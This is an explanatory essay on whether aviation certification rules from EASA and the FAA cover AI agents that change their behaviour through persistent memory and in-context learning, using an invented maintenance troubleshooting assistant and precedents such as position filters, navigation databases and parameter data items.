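# In-context learning and persistent agent memory as learning after certification

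## What certification fixes and what an AI agent can still change

In-context learning and persistent memory let an AI system change its behaviour in use without changing its model's weights, the numbers set during training. In-context learning is improvement at a task caused by examples or information in the text that the model is reading. Persistent memory is a store that the system writes for itself and reads in later sessions. Both are relevant to certification, the formal approval that a defined system meets its safety requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits its guidance for machine learning to frozen models, whose weights no longer change after approval. Whether a system with a frozen model can keep learning hardly mattered for the networks that EASA first studied, which find runways and other aircraft in camera images, but it matters for AI agents.

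In an invented example, an airline's maintenance department uses a troubleshooting assistant built on a language model. When a mechanic types in a fault message, the assistant lists the likely causes in order, with the manual pages for each. The regulator approved it in January with frozen weights. After every repair, the assistant writes itself a short note on what the fault turned out to be, and it reads the relevant notes before it answers the next question. When a mechanic reported an overheat warning from the air ducts in January, the assistant advised checking the sensor first. In July, another mechanic reports the same warning in the same words, and the assistant puts a valve first because eleven of its notes list that valve as the cause. The weights have not changed. The July advice may be better, if this fleet has worn valves, or worse, if one hurried shift kept replacing valves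 that were fine. Has the assistant learned since its approval, and does the approval still cover it?

A tool of this kind could well fall under EASA's guidelines, which cover systems that support maintenance tasks where a mistake could make an aircraft unsafe.

### Why tracing code to requirements fails for a trained model

Aviation authorities approve ordinary software through development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a system's requirements, design and implementation. Engineers draw the process as a V. The left arm runs down from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each system, and then for each item of software and hardware. The right arm runs back up through tests that check each level against its requirements. An inspector can trace a piece of code to the requirement it implements.

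No requirement explains why a particular parameter in a neural network has the value it has, because the training data and the learning algorithm produced it together. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report for EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, estimates that a network that detects objects in a 12-megapixel aircraft camera image can have around 100 million parameters. Engineers also tend to use learning where they cannot easily write the function down, so requirements detailed enough to trace would remove much of the reason for training a model.

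EASA (2026) similarly told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, goes further and calls the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying AI-based systems. EASA takes a slightly milder position, keeping requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and replacing it only in the layers that depend on learning.

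The replacement is learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The AI component must then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalize to data it has not seen, and remain robust under adverse conditions. Unlike development assurance, which covers errors in a design, learning assurance covers errors in the learning process. Under EASA's guidance, that process ends before the system enters service.

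### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean developed a procedure for producing this evidence in an earlier project, which ended in March 2020. The procedure adds a second V for the data and the training, making the diagram a W. Cima and colleagues list the steps, and EASA sets objectives for each.

1. Requirements and operational design domain. The applicant describes how people will use the system and then declares the operational design domain, the conditions under which the AI component should work. This is a set of parameters with a range and a distribution for each, plus the dependencies between them. For a camera the parameters include brightness and the blur that vibration causes. For the troubleshooting assistant they would presumably include aircraft types, fault codes and manual revisions, but it is much harder to put a range on free text than on brightness. Werner (2026), in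 *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

2. Data management. Engineers collect, label and clean data from inside the domain and divide them into a training set, a validation set for tuning the settings, and a test set. They check that the data cover the whole domain and that conditions occur in roughly the proportions expected in service. In safety-related applications the test set may share no data point with the other two.

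3. Training. The applicant first settles the model's architecture, the learning algorithm and the acceptable error levels, and confirms that the system cannot carry on updating its weights in operation. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights to fit the training data. Engineers check the result on the validation set and repeat the cycle until the model performs as required.

4. Verification of the learning process. Now the test set comes out. Engineers also examine whether small disturbances in the training data would have produced a very different model, and whether small disturbances in the input produce very different outputs. They try rare conditions, inputs from outside the domain and inputs chosen to mislead the model. A poor result sends them back to the data or the training settings, and it may spoil the test set, in which case they have to build a new one.

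5. Implementation on the target hardware. The computers used for training run a network forward, to compute an output, and backward, to work out how each weight should change. The aircraft's computer only needs the forward direction. Engineers therefore strip out the gradients (the quantities that guide each weight's adjustment), turn the weights into constants and convert the model to a format that the hardware can run. The installed version lacks the machinery to adjust its own weights, whatever anyone intends.

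6. Verification of the model as installed. Engineers run the test set again on the target hardware and explain any difference from the earlier results. They measure execution time and memory use, and test the component together with its sensors and neighbouring systems.

7. Verification against requirements. A further check confirms that the data sets and the tests really covered the declared domain, including all pairs of its parameters. Conventional methods then verify each requirement with the AI component integrated into the full system.

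EASA wants the applicant to freeze the weights and also to use version control for the collected data, the three data sets and the tools that transformed the data, so that a later reviewer can reconstruct how the frozen model was produced.

The hardest thing to show in all this is that the model will do about as well in service as it did in development. EASA asks applicants to put a number on it. Let E_in be the model's error on the training data and E_out its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap G is the distance between them, and the applicant should show that

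P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. One classical bound of this type, for N training examples, is

G < √[ (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N ]

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. As a rough illustration, if d is 100 million, about the parameter count of the camera network above, and N is a billion, the formula gives a gap of about 0.55. A model with a 1% error in training would then be guaranteed only an error of at most 56% in service, which is worthless. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data, and directs applicants to bounds computed from a large separate test set instead.

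Whichever bound the applicant chooses, it depends on two assumptions. Operational data must come from the same distribution as the development data, and the function that runs in service must be the one the engineers tested. EASA expects the first assumption to fail sometimes, so it asks for monitoring of inputs against the declared domain and wants developers to watch for model drift, its term for an environment that has moved away from the training data. The second assumption is easy to secure for a camera network that keeps nothing from one flight to the next, because developers can freeze the weights, check the installed copy, and control any later change. It is harder to secure for an agent, which can also store information outside its weights.

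### The parts of an agent

An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, which is the instructions, tools and program code that let it carry out a task over many steps. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build such systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for much the same thing as the scaffold. They write that developers first looked for capability in the weights, then in the context (the text and other input that the model can read when it produces its next output), and now increasingly in the harness and the stores attached to it. In one of their examples, stored project notes, written procedures and fixed tool interfaces make it easier for an agent to add a feature to a large body of software, even if the base model hasn't changed. Zhou and colleagues argue that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changes of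 this kind.

Who can make such changes and how long they last both matter for certification. The table shows the usual arrangement, but a particular deployment may grant more or fewer permissions.

| Part | What it holds | Who can change it after release | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training set | The model's provider, by further training or by substituting another model | Until the provider's next change |
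| Context | Instructions, the current question, results from tools, retrieved passages | The user, the operator and the agent itself, whose own earlier outputs become part of it | Usually until the session ends or the text drops out of the model's view |
| Retrieval store | Manuals, bulletins and other documents | Whoever maintains the store, and indirectly anyone whose documents it takes in | Until someone replaces or deletes the document |
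| Persistent memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent; the operator can usually edit or erase them; users influence them through what they tell the agent | Across sessions, until the agent or the operator overwrites or deletes the note |
| Scaffold | Standing instructions, tools, program code | The provider or the operator, and also the agent if it has permission to write there | Until the next edit |

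The two stores affect the model through its context. A note about a valve has no effect on the assistant's advice until the scaffold copies it into the text the model reads. So when the model answered in July, its weights were the same as in January, but its context was different because the memory had grown.

Step 5 of the W-shaped process covers the first row of the table. Some of the other rows could fit existing practices with little change. An operator could put the standing instructions and tools under the same version control as the training data, and a retrieval store that holds only approved manuals is similar to the controlled documents mechanics already use. Persistent memory is harder to fit into these practices because the agent writes the entries itself between repairs, and no engineer reviews them unless the operator has arranged for it.

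### What an approval would mean

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are not certified in the aviation sense. Their developers test them before release but do not take a defined system through the steps above for a declared domain. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, would not fit them well either. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), which developers of frontier models use heavily. It leaves large language models to later issues. EASA also said that it would at first accept no machine-learning components at the highest levels of criticality. The paper is guidance in anticipation of rules that do not yet exist.

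EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft would widen the scope to include reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous applications. According to an unsigned blog summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it also cautiously begins to allow off-the-shelf language models, under strict limits on criticality. EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September 2026 conference.

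The rules therefore do not yet fully cover systems like the troubleshooting assistant. Whether it has learned since its approval depends partly on whether such an approval would have covered only the model file, or also the notebook and the permission to write in it.

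## How aviation rules define online learning and why they exclude it

EASA's concept papers leave online learning outside the scope of their guidance, but they do not ban learning in service. The first issue, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (2021), covers only offline learning in which the model is frozen at the time of approval. The second issue, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), keeps that sentence almost unchanged, but makes two edits that matter for an agent that keeps notes. It drops one word from the exclusion and redefines another term in the glossary.

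| | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Offline learning, with the model frozen at approval | The same |
| Not covered | "adaptive or online learning processes" | "online learning processes" |
| Online learning | Learning in which the model's parameters "can be updated" from data acquired in operation | Learning during operations in which the parameters "are updated continuously" from such data |
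| Adaptivity | Of the learning process: the ability to improve performance by learning from experience | Of the system: the ability to change an active feedback process so as to maintain performance after failures, threats or changes in the environment |

The troubleshooting assistant would probably have counted as adaptive under the 2021 entry on adaptivity. That entry doesn't mention parameters, and the assistant can fairly be said to learn from experience, since its July advice draws on the repairs it has recorded since January. In the 2024 glossary, "adaptive learning" appears only as another name for online learning, which means updating parameters.

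EASA most likely made the edit because Issue 02 added Level 2 systems, which work in a team with a person. EASA lists adaptivity among the capabilities such a system needs, so excluding all adaptive systems would have contradicted that. If that is the reason, EASA was making its terms consistent and probably did not mean to admit systems that learn in some other way.

The word "continuously" in the 2024 definition creates a minor ambiguity. If a provider retrained a model every Sunday on the week's data, that would be online learning under the 2021 definition but arguably not under the 2024 one, since a weekly batch is not continuous. The model would fall outside the guidance anyway because it would not stay frozen. Exclusion therefore depends mainly on the requirement that the model be frozen, which an agent whose weights never change meets.

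### From guidance to rules

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis, so the 2024 definitions could well carry over into the rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published the proposal in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. As of 10 September, EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

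EASA has stated its position on learning more bluntly in the aviation training press. In 2026, Halldale's article *Navigating the Runway* quoted the agency as saying that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Learning should happen offline, and new versions of a model should be introduced through a controlled, documented process. Operators would monitor the system in service for falling performance and new risks. EASA also told Halldale that the proposal prevents "adaptive or continuous learning" in safety-related systems, using again the word that Issue 02 had dropped.

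"Not permitted" is stronger than "not covered". If the guidance doesn't cover a system, the applicant has no ready-made way to show that it is safe but could still propose one, which a prohibition would rule out. However, "not permitted" comes from a quotation in a trade article, not from the text of a rule. If the final rules adopt the glossary of Issue 02, "adaptive learning" will again refer only to parameters.

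The troubleshooting assistant would count as Level 1, because the mechanic makes the decision and does the work. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals of Level 2 or Level 3A systems before 2035. Level 1 systems such as this assistant are therefore likely to reach inspectors first, so the question may come up early.

In its June announcement of Proposed Issue 03, EASA mentions neither online learning nor large language models. Adding reinforcement learning to the scope does not by itself relax the exclusion of online learning, since developers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before release. The omission of language models is more pressing, because EASA's current roadmap includes no concept paper after Issue 03 that could cover them.

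### The American distinction and the industry standard

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly distinguishes two kinds of AI in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. Learned AI finishes learning before it enters service and is then static, while learning AI continues to learn in operation. The FAA treats the two as different problems for safety assurance. The labels alone don't specify where the learning has to be stored. The assistant's language model is clearly learned AI, but the assistant as a whole, including its notebook, looks much more like learning AI.

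Industry has also started with the easier case. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have a joint group working on a machine learning standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The first edition is limited to supervised learning done offline, so it will not help an applicant whose system learns in service. The group was still working on the standard when EASA published Issue 02, in which EASA said it would draw on the result to complete its own list of acceptable ways to show compliance.

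### Why engineers want the model to stay fixed

An approval rests on evidence about one particular function. Write the model as

y = f(x; θ₀)

where x is the input, y is the output and θ₀ stands for the weights on the day of approval. The tests in the W-shaped process are tests of this function. If the system learns online, an update rule U changes the weights each time new operational data d arrive:

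θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, dₜ)

After a hundred updates the aircraft is running f(x; θ₁₀₀), which nobody has tested. The applicant would have to show that the system is safe for every set of weights that U could reach from any plausible history of data. Test results for θ₀ contribute little to that. The history depends partly on the system, because a controller's commands affect the flight data that it learns from next. Aircraft that leave the factory identical will end up with different weights, so the manufacturer can learn less about the others from a fault in one.

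Engineers met this problem decades ago in adaptive flight control, where a controller adjusts its own settings in the air. The third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA flew with the US military, had a controller that kept raising its gain (how strongly it reacts to an error) until it detected the start of an oscillation, and then lowered it. This worked on dozens of flights. On 15 November 1967, the aircraft entered a spin at very high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin into a dive, but the controller went into a sustained oscillation and failed to reduce its gain. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. Investigators found other causes, including an electrical disturbance and the pilot's probable disorientation, so the accident can't be attributed to adaptive control alone. But it shows how an adjustment rule with a good record can fail in a state its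 designers had not explored.

NASA returned to the idea in the 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter, using a neural network that adapted in flight. Engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one of the moving tail surfaces, and pilots flew in formation with the adaptation switched on and then off. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but in roll it introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's reactions reinforce each other. This was one aircraft with one simulated failure, but certifiers worry about this pattern because a change that improves control on one axis can worsen it on another.

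Neither case proves that adaptive systems can never be certified. *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study that the FAA published in 2016, sets out the types of requirement that adaptive software should meet and compares them with the objectives in DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software. Under this approach, verification has to cover the process of adaptation as well as its starting point. For a flight controller, a requirement might be that the gains settle within a set number of seconds and never leave a stated range. Control engineers can sometimes prove such properties because the controller adapts a modest set of numbers according to a known equation, but there is no such equation for an agent's notes in English.

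### A growing memory under the definitions

The definitions in Issue 02 fit together tightly. EASA defines a machine-learning model as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. Training is the process of optimising its parameters, and inference is the process of giving the model an input and computing the output. Now add a memory m to the formula:

yₜ = f(xₜ, mₜ; θ₀)

mₜ₊₁ = W(mₜ, xₜ, yₜ, rₜ)

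Here x is the mechanic's question, y is the assistant's advice, r is what the repair revealed and W is the procedure by which the assistant writes its notes. The second line has the same form as the update rule for online learning, because experience changes something the system stores, and what it stores affects the next output. But θ₀ never changes. On a literal reading, the assistant performs inference every time it reads its notes and never performs training or online learning. It also meets the positive condition that the model be frozen at approval, so nothing in the sentence on learning excludes it.

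Other entries in the same glossary support the opposite conclusion. EASA describes machine learning in general as letting computers "evolve behaviours based on observing data", and the assistant has done this since January. EASA defines a training data set as data that goes into a model "in order to establish its behaviour". That would describe the eleven notes about the valve, but EASA reserves the term for data used in development. Under the glossary's definition, a system is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. The two mechanics typed the same words and received different advice, so the assistant is deterministic only if the notes count as part of the input.

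### Whether other provisions would catch it

An inspector could try to stop the notebook from growing unchecked without relying on the definition of online learning, because applicants take more than the model through learning assurance. They take what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, "a defined and bounded collection" of hardware and software that includes the processing steps before and after the model. The words "defined and bounded" are new in Issue 02. Code that selects notes and places them in front of the model is surely a processing step before the model, and it would be odd to include that code but leave out the store it reads from. On this view, the notebook is part of what the regulator approved, and it is hard to call the collection bounded if it grows after every repair.

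However, Issue 02 classes such parts as traditional items and leaves them to existing guidance, so learning assurance does not cover the notebook. The existing guidance is fairly strict for software on board an aircraft. Under DO-178C, a set of data that influences what a program does without changing its code is called a parameter data item, and applicants manage each one separately under configuration control. The notebook fits this description, but it is not managed this way, because the program rewrites it between repairs and nobody releases the new version. DO-178C would not normally apply to the troubleshooting assistant anyway, because it runs on a computer in a maintenance department.

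An applicant might also define the constituent more narrowly and treat the notebook as an outside database. The notes would then be inputs, which have to lie within the operational design domain. The applicant would have to declare parameters for the notes and test the model on notes that resemble those it will receive in service. Limiting the number of notes is easy, but limiting their content is harder because it depends on how mechanics behave and on the assistant's own earlier advice.

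EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that lies inside the declared ranges only because the applicant left out a parameter that would have placed it outside. If the applicant had declared the number and length of the notes, but not how far they agree with one another, eleven notes that attribute a fault to the same valve could be a novelty. The monitoring would pass them because every declared value was in range.

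Configuration management looks at first like the natural place to catch a changing store. The objective, CM-01, asks applicants to keep the constituent's life-cycle data under version and change control. Where EASA explains how this applies to reused models, however, it concentrates on the version, the documentation and the change history of the model itself. It lists four changes that an approved model may undergo:

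- installation in a new setting
- use for a new function
- a new development environment
- a new computing platform

None of them is a change in stored data.

EASA's example of the first is a function approved for one airport that someone wants to use at another. Even if the weights don't change, the applicant has to collect, label and check data for the new conditions and revisit most of the learning objectives, including the one on generalisation bounds. So under Issue 02, unchanged weights are not enough to carry an approval over to new circumstances. This process starts when a person decides to move the system. No one makes such a decision when the assistant writes its twelfth note, so a change procedure that depends on a request would not start.

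EASA also wants applicants who use only some functions of an off-the-shelf model to deactivate the others, a provision that fits language models badly. The airline could quickly switch off the assistant's permission to write notes, but it is much less clear how anyone would switch off a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text it is given.

An inspector who reads Issue 02 for its purpose therefore has good grounds to object to an uncontrolled memory. The strongest grounds are the boundary of the constituent and the operational design domain, but both depend on how the applicant describes the system. Two airlines running the same assistant could have to meet different objectives if one submits the notebook as part of the constituent and the other submits it as an outside database.

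## When a change in stored data counts as learning

A test for learning that looks only at a system's weights misses every change stored elsewhere, as EASA's parameter-based definition does. Behaviour is a better starting point. The formula for the assistant and its notebook fits any system if m stands for whatever the system stores outside its weights θ and can use when it answers an input x:

y = f(x, m; θ)

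A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so strictly speaking, f gives a probability for each possible answer. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) uses nearly the same formula for agents in general and attributes memory's effect to what the agent retrieves, with no update to θ.

The regulator in January approved f(x, m₀; θ₀), where m₀ is the notebook on the day of approval. At a later time t the airline is running f(x, mₜ; θ₀). Freezing θ keeps the answers the same only if m stays the same too. If m is going to change, the applicant can still rely on the January evidence by showing that the changes are harmless:

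f(x, m; θ₀) meets the requirements for every x in the declared domain and every m in M

Here M is the set of states the memory could reach. How hard this is to show depends mostly on how much the memory may hold. Suppose it records only which of five causes led to each of the last twenty repairs. If the assistant uses only the total for each cause, there are 10,626 possible memories, and a computer could test them all. If the order of the repairs also affects the answer, there are about 95 trillion. There is no useful count for free-text notes, so the applicant would need an argument that covers whole classes of notes.

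It also matters which notes the model reads. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, separates the whole store from the part that the agent retrieves for a particular input. If the scaffold has room for ten notes and the assistant writes an eleventh, the new note may push out an old one. The advice can then change because the model no longer reads the old note.

### Definitions that do not mention parameters

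The best-known definition of machine learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook. In the wording of Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. The definition does not refer to parameters. For the assistant, E would be the recorded repairs, T would be ranking the causes of a fault, and P might be how often it ranks the true cause first. If the July advice is better by that measure because of the notes, the assistant has learned.

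Older definitions of learning also leave open where the change is stored. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, quoted in Maclin's course slides *Machine Learning*, requires a change that lets a system do the same task, or similar ones, more effectively next time. Ryszard Michalski's 1986 definition requires only that the system construct or modify representations of what it experiences. People who build agents use the word in the same way. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a stored skill, carries it out with a frozen model and then revises the skill based on the result. The paper calls this "deployment-time learning".

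Mitchell's definition is too broad for certification in one respect. Riddle (1999) pointed out in lecture notes at the University of Auckland that it covers simple caching, and even a database whose users update its entries, because the database gets better at answering queries. Few inspectors would want to treat every corrected entry as learning.

Mitchell's definition is also too narrow, because it counts only improvement. If mechanics on a hurried shift fill the notebook with wrong diagnoses and the assistant's advice gets worse, the assistant has not learned anything in Mitchell's sense, but an inspector would want to catch the change. The choice of performance measure, P, can also hide a decline. An airline might measure how often the assistant's first suggestion matches the cause that the mechanic records. If mechanics start replacing good valves because the assistant suggests it, and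 then record the valve as the cause, that score rises while the diagnoses get worse. Certification therefore needs the wider notion of adaptation, which is any change in behaviour, for better or worse, that results from what a system encounters in use.

### How one stored case changes many answers

One of the simplest learning programs, the nearest-neighbour classifier, has no training step. It stores past cases with their labels and gives each new query the label of the closest case. For example, a classifier might read a vibration sensor on a scale from 0 to 10 and store two cases, a reading of 2 labelled normal and a reading of 8 labelled fault. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 5, so the program labels a reading of 4.5 as normal.

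A mechanic then finds a fault at a reading of 4, and the program stores 4 = fault. The boundary moves to 3, halfway between 2 and 4. The program now reports a fault for the reading of 4.5, which is only 0.5 away from a known fault. It also changes its answer for every other query between 3 and 5, a fifth of the scale, though it has stored only one reading in that range. Nobody has changed the code. In the notation above, m has gained one entry, while θ, here the rule for measuring distance, has stayed the same.

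If the mechanic mislabelled the case, the program will now raise false alarms across that whole range. The opposite error would be more dangerous. If the program had stored 6 = normal instead, the boundary would have moved to 7, and the program would pass faulty machines with readings between 5 and 7.

Engineers could limit the effect in at least two ways. They could keep the boundary at 5 and let a stored case override it only for an exact match, so that storing 4 = fault would change only the answer at 4. Or they could keep the nearest-neighbour rule but stop the boundary from moving outside the range 4 to 6. Readings below 4 would then count as normal and readings above 6 as faults, whatever the program stored. The engineers would still have to show that either answer is acceptable between 4 and 6, but they could do that before the program entered service.

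### Four questions to ask of a stored change

The example suggests four questions that apply to a change wherever it is stored.

1. Does the change persist? Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, define learning as updating an agent's knowledge, reasoning procedures or parameters in ways that last from one episode to the next. A value that disappears within seconds would not qualify.
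2. Does it reach cases beyond the item stored? The new case at 4 changed the answer at 4.5. An exact-match override would not have.
3. Did it come from the system's own operation, or did someone outside supply it?
4. Did anyone verify its effect before the system relied on it?

For a certifier, a change in stored data counts as learning if it persists, has effects beyond the stored item, and comes from the system's own operation. This does not depend on whether anyone has verified the change. An engineer can check a learned change before releasing it, and a change that a person typed in can be dangerous if nobody checks it.

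Aviation already approves several kinds of system whose stored data change. The table compares them with a nearest-neighbour classifier that adds cases in service.

| Stored data | Persists? | Reaches beyond the item? | From the system's own operation? | Effect verified beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless engineers have bounded the boundary |
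| A filter's position estimate | Briefly | Yes, it affects the next estimates | Yes | Yes, by analysis and test of the filter |
| Navigation database | Until the next edition | Little | No | Yes, through the supplier's accepted process |
| Parameter data items | Yes | Often | Usually not | Yes: format and ranges at approval, values before use |
| User-modifiable software | Yes | Sometimes | No | The limits on it, but not each modification |

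### A position filter

A navigation computer never fully trusts a single measurement. It predicts where the aircraft should be and then corrects the prediction part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

If the prediction is 100.0 km along the route, the measurement is 100.4 km and the gain K is 0.25, the new estimate is 100.1 km. The computer stores this estimate and uses it for the next prediction, so the same measurement can produce different outputs at different times. The filter's behaviour depends on m, as the formula for y shows.

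However, the stored value does not last. If the predictions are otherwise accurate, three-quarters of any error in the estimate remains after each step, and about 0.3% remains after twenty. Engineers can calculate this before the first flight because K and the equation are fixed. Regulators treat such a filter as ordinary airborne software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as a way to show compliance. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to test filters over multiple iterations, so the evidence covers the changing state as well as single outputs.

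A filter that retuned K from its own errors and kept the new value for the next flight would count as learning. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) makes a similar distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive systems. Its example of a non-adaptive process is a computer that looks up its parameters in a table by airspeed and outside temperature. The computer's behaviour changes in flight, but engineers have analysed every entry in advance. An adaptive system refines its parameters by monitoring its own performance, so engineers can predict how it will perform only if they know its learning history. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that controllers with scheduled gains were in use, but that controllers that learn had not reached commercial service because they were difficult to certify.

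Regulators have also applied the idea of a tested range to gains that engineers change by hand. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49, 2003) suggested that a gain change in an older system might count as minor if the new value lay within a range that the applicant had originally tested and won approval for. The FAA cancelled the order in 2018, but the same reasoning applies to the boundary that must stay within the range from 4 to 6.

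### Navigation databases

A navigation database contains the waypoints, routes and approach procedures that the flight computer uses, and suppliers normally issue a new edition every 28 days. The four questions support the more sensible view that the aircraft isn't learning when it receives a new edition, whereas Riddle's reading of Mitchell implies that it is. The new data persist until the next edition, but they come from surveyors and aviation authorities, not from the aircraft's own flights. A corrected waypoint changes only the routes that use it.

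Aircraft have relied on these databases since the 1970s, but the FAA had no means of overseeing them until 2005. Its current method is in the FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016). Instead of approving each edition, the agency evaluates the process that produces it, and operators can then load updates without going through the approval procedure for a design change. The conditions are fairly demanding:

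- The manufacturer defines data quality requirements, which cover accuracy, resolution, assurance level, traceability, timeliness, completeness and format. It has to demonstrate that data of this quality will support what the equipment is meant to do.
- The supplier shows that its process meets the standard DO-200B and receives a letter of acceptance. A Type 1 letter covers the process alone, while a Type 2 letter also covers compatibility with named equipment.
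- The supplier audits itself at least once a year and reports any confirmed error that could affect safety within 72 hours. If it wants to make a major change to the process, it needs the FAA's acceptance first.

In a Type 1 letter to Boeing Digital Aviation Solutions, the FAA (2023) accepted the company's processing of navigation data but did not authorise it to supply the data directly to airlines for loading into aircraft. If there is no letter of either type, the FAA treats every update that could affect safety as a change to the approved equipment or installation.

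An airline can also create data for its own exclusive use, which the FAA calls tailored data. The airline alone is responsible for verifying the data, and the supplier must not pass them to anyone else. Tailored data are the closest the arrangement comes to a private notebook, although people at the airline, not the navigation system, create the entries.

Accepting a process in place of its products works because everyone can say what a good product is. For example, someone can check a runway's coordinates against an official source. The supplier also has to verify and validate anything it obtains from an unofficial source.

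### Parameter data items

The FAA's database guidance excludes parameter data items, which developers manage separately from a program's code. DO-178C has two objectives for these items, and the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) explains how the two objectives differ. The Forum is a joint user group of EUROCAE and its American counterpart RTCA, and its papers are not binding.

The first objective is that the file be correct and complete. It must have the structure defined in the requirements and contain nothing they don't define, and every element must have the correct value and be consistent with the others. The second is that verification has covered every element, much as testers must show that they have exercised all of a program's code. The correctness objective applies down to Level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects, while the coverage objective applies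 only at the more critical Levels A, B and C.

Requiring entries to be consistent with each other is useful for any store that influences behaviour, because two entries can each be acceptable alone but wrong together. Checking each new entry on its own will miss this problem.

Manufacturers often fill in these files after certification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of an engine controller that uses a pressure sensor to work out fuel flow. An error could make the engine flame out, so the software is Level A. Each sensor is slightly different, so the factory calibrates it and loads a table of corrections for that unit. There could be hundreds or thousands of tables, too many to create in advance. The applicant therefore fixes the table's size and permitted range of values, and tests the software with one or a few sample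 tables before certification. The factory checks the actual values later, in the acceptance test for each controller.

This is probably the closest precedent for approving a system before anyone knows what its memory will contain. As in the nearest-neighbour cases, a correction can affect readings that nobody measured if the software interpolates between entries. But the factory makes the measurements and checks the result before the engine flies. When maintenance staff later update such data, for example an engine's thrust settings, they follow an approved method such as a service bulletin.

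In another of the Forum's examples, an aircraft manufacturer loads data that describe how the flight controls are rigged on a particular aircraft. The software typically rejects values outside the valid range, but a wrong value within that range could still affect safety, so the manufacturer has to verify the actual file. For files that an applicant completes before certification, such as those that define the messages on a data bus, any later change requires an impact analysis, new verification and recertification.

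EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* and its FAA counterpart let some developers keep using processes from the older DO-178B, but the regulator should already have accepted the developer's process for configuration data on an earlier certified project. In China, *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* (Zhong, Tan and colleagues, 2025) recommends approving data embedded in a program along with that program, and treating standalone data as a separate software configuration.

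### User-modifiable software

DO-178C also lets applicants set aside a part of the software that the airline may change without regulatory review of each change. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, parameter data can be put in this class only if the applicant establishes that they have no adverse effect on safety, operational capabilities, crew workload, the parts of the software that users may not modify, or the mechanism that protects those parts. Neither the engine calibration table nor the rigging data would meet this condition.

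The FAA adds that applicants must develop the modifiable part to at least the software level assigned to it. Under Order 8110.49, which is no longer in force, the user took over responsibility for configuration management, quality assurance and verification at the time of modification, and had to follow approved procedures with approved tools. A user who altered the protected part violated the aircraft's type design, and the FAA could withdraw its type certificate. The order also recommended considering a log of modifications so that authorities could review them.

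The regulator can let the airline decide the contents because the applicant has already shown that no permitted content can do harm. This is easy to show for the welcome message on a cabin screen. But if a language model reads stored free text before it gives maintenance advice, the applicant would have to know how the model responds to any text the store might contain.

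## In-context learning and weights that change during use

Any effect the troubleshooting assistant's notes have on its advice comes through in-context learning. As a simple example of in-context learning, suppose someone types "RED 4 = 8, RED 7 = 14, BLUE 4 = 5, BLUE 7 = 8, RED 5 =" into a language model. A capable model answers 10, because in these examples RED doubles a number and BLUE adds one. If the first two examples had been "RED 4 = 12" and "RED 7 = 21", the answer would be 15. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and the meaning of RED does not carry over to the next conversation.

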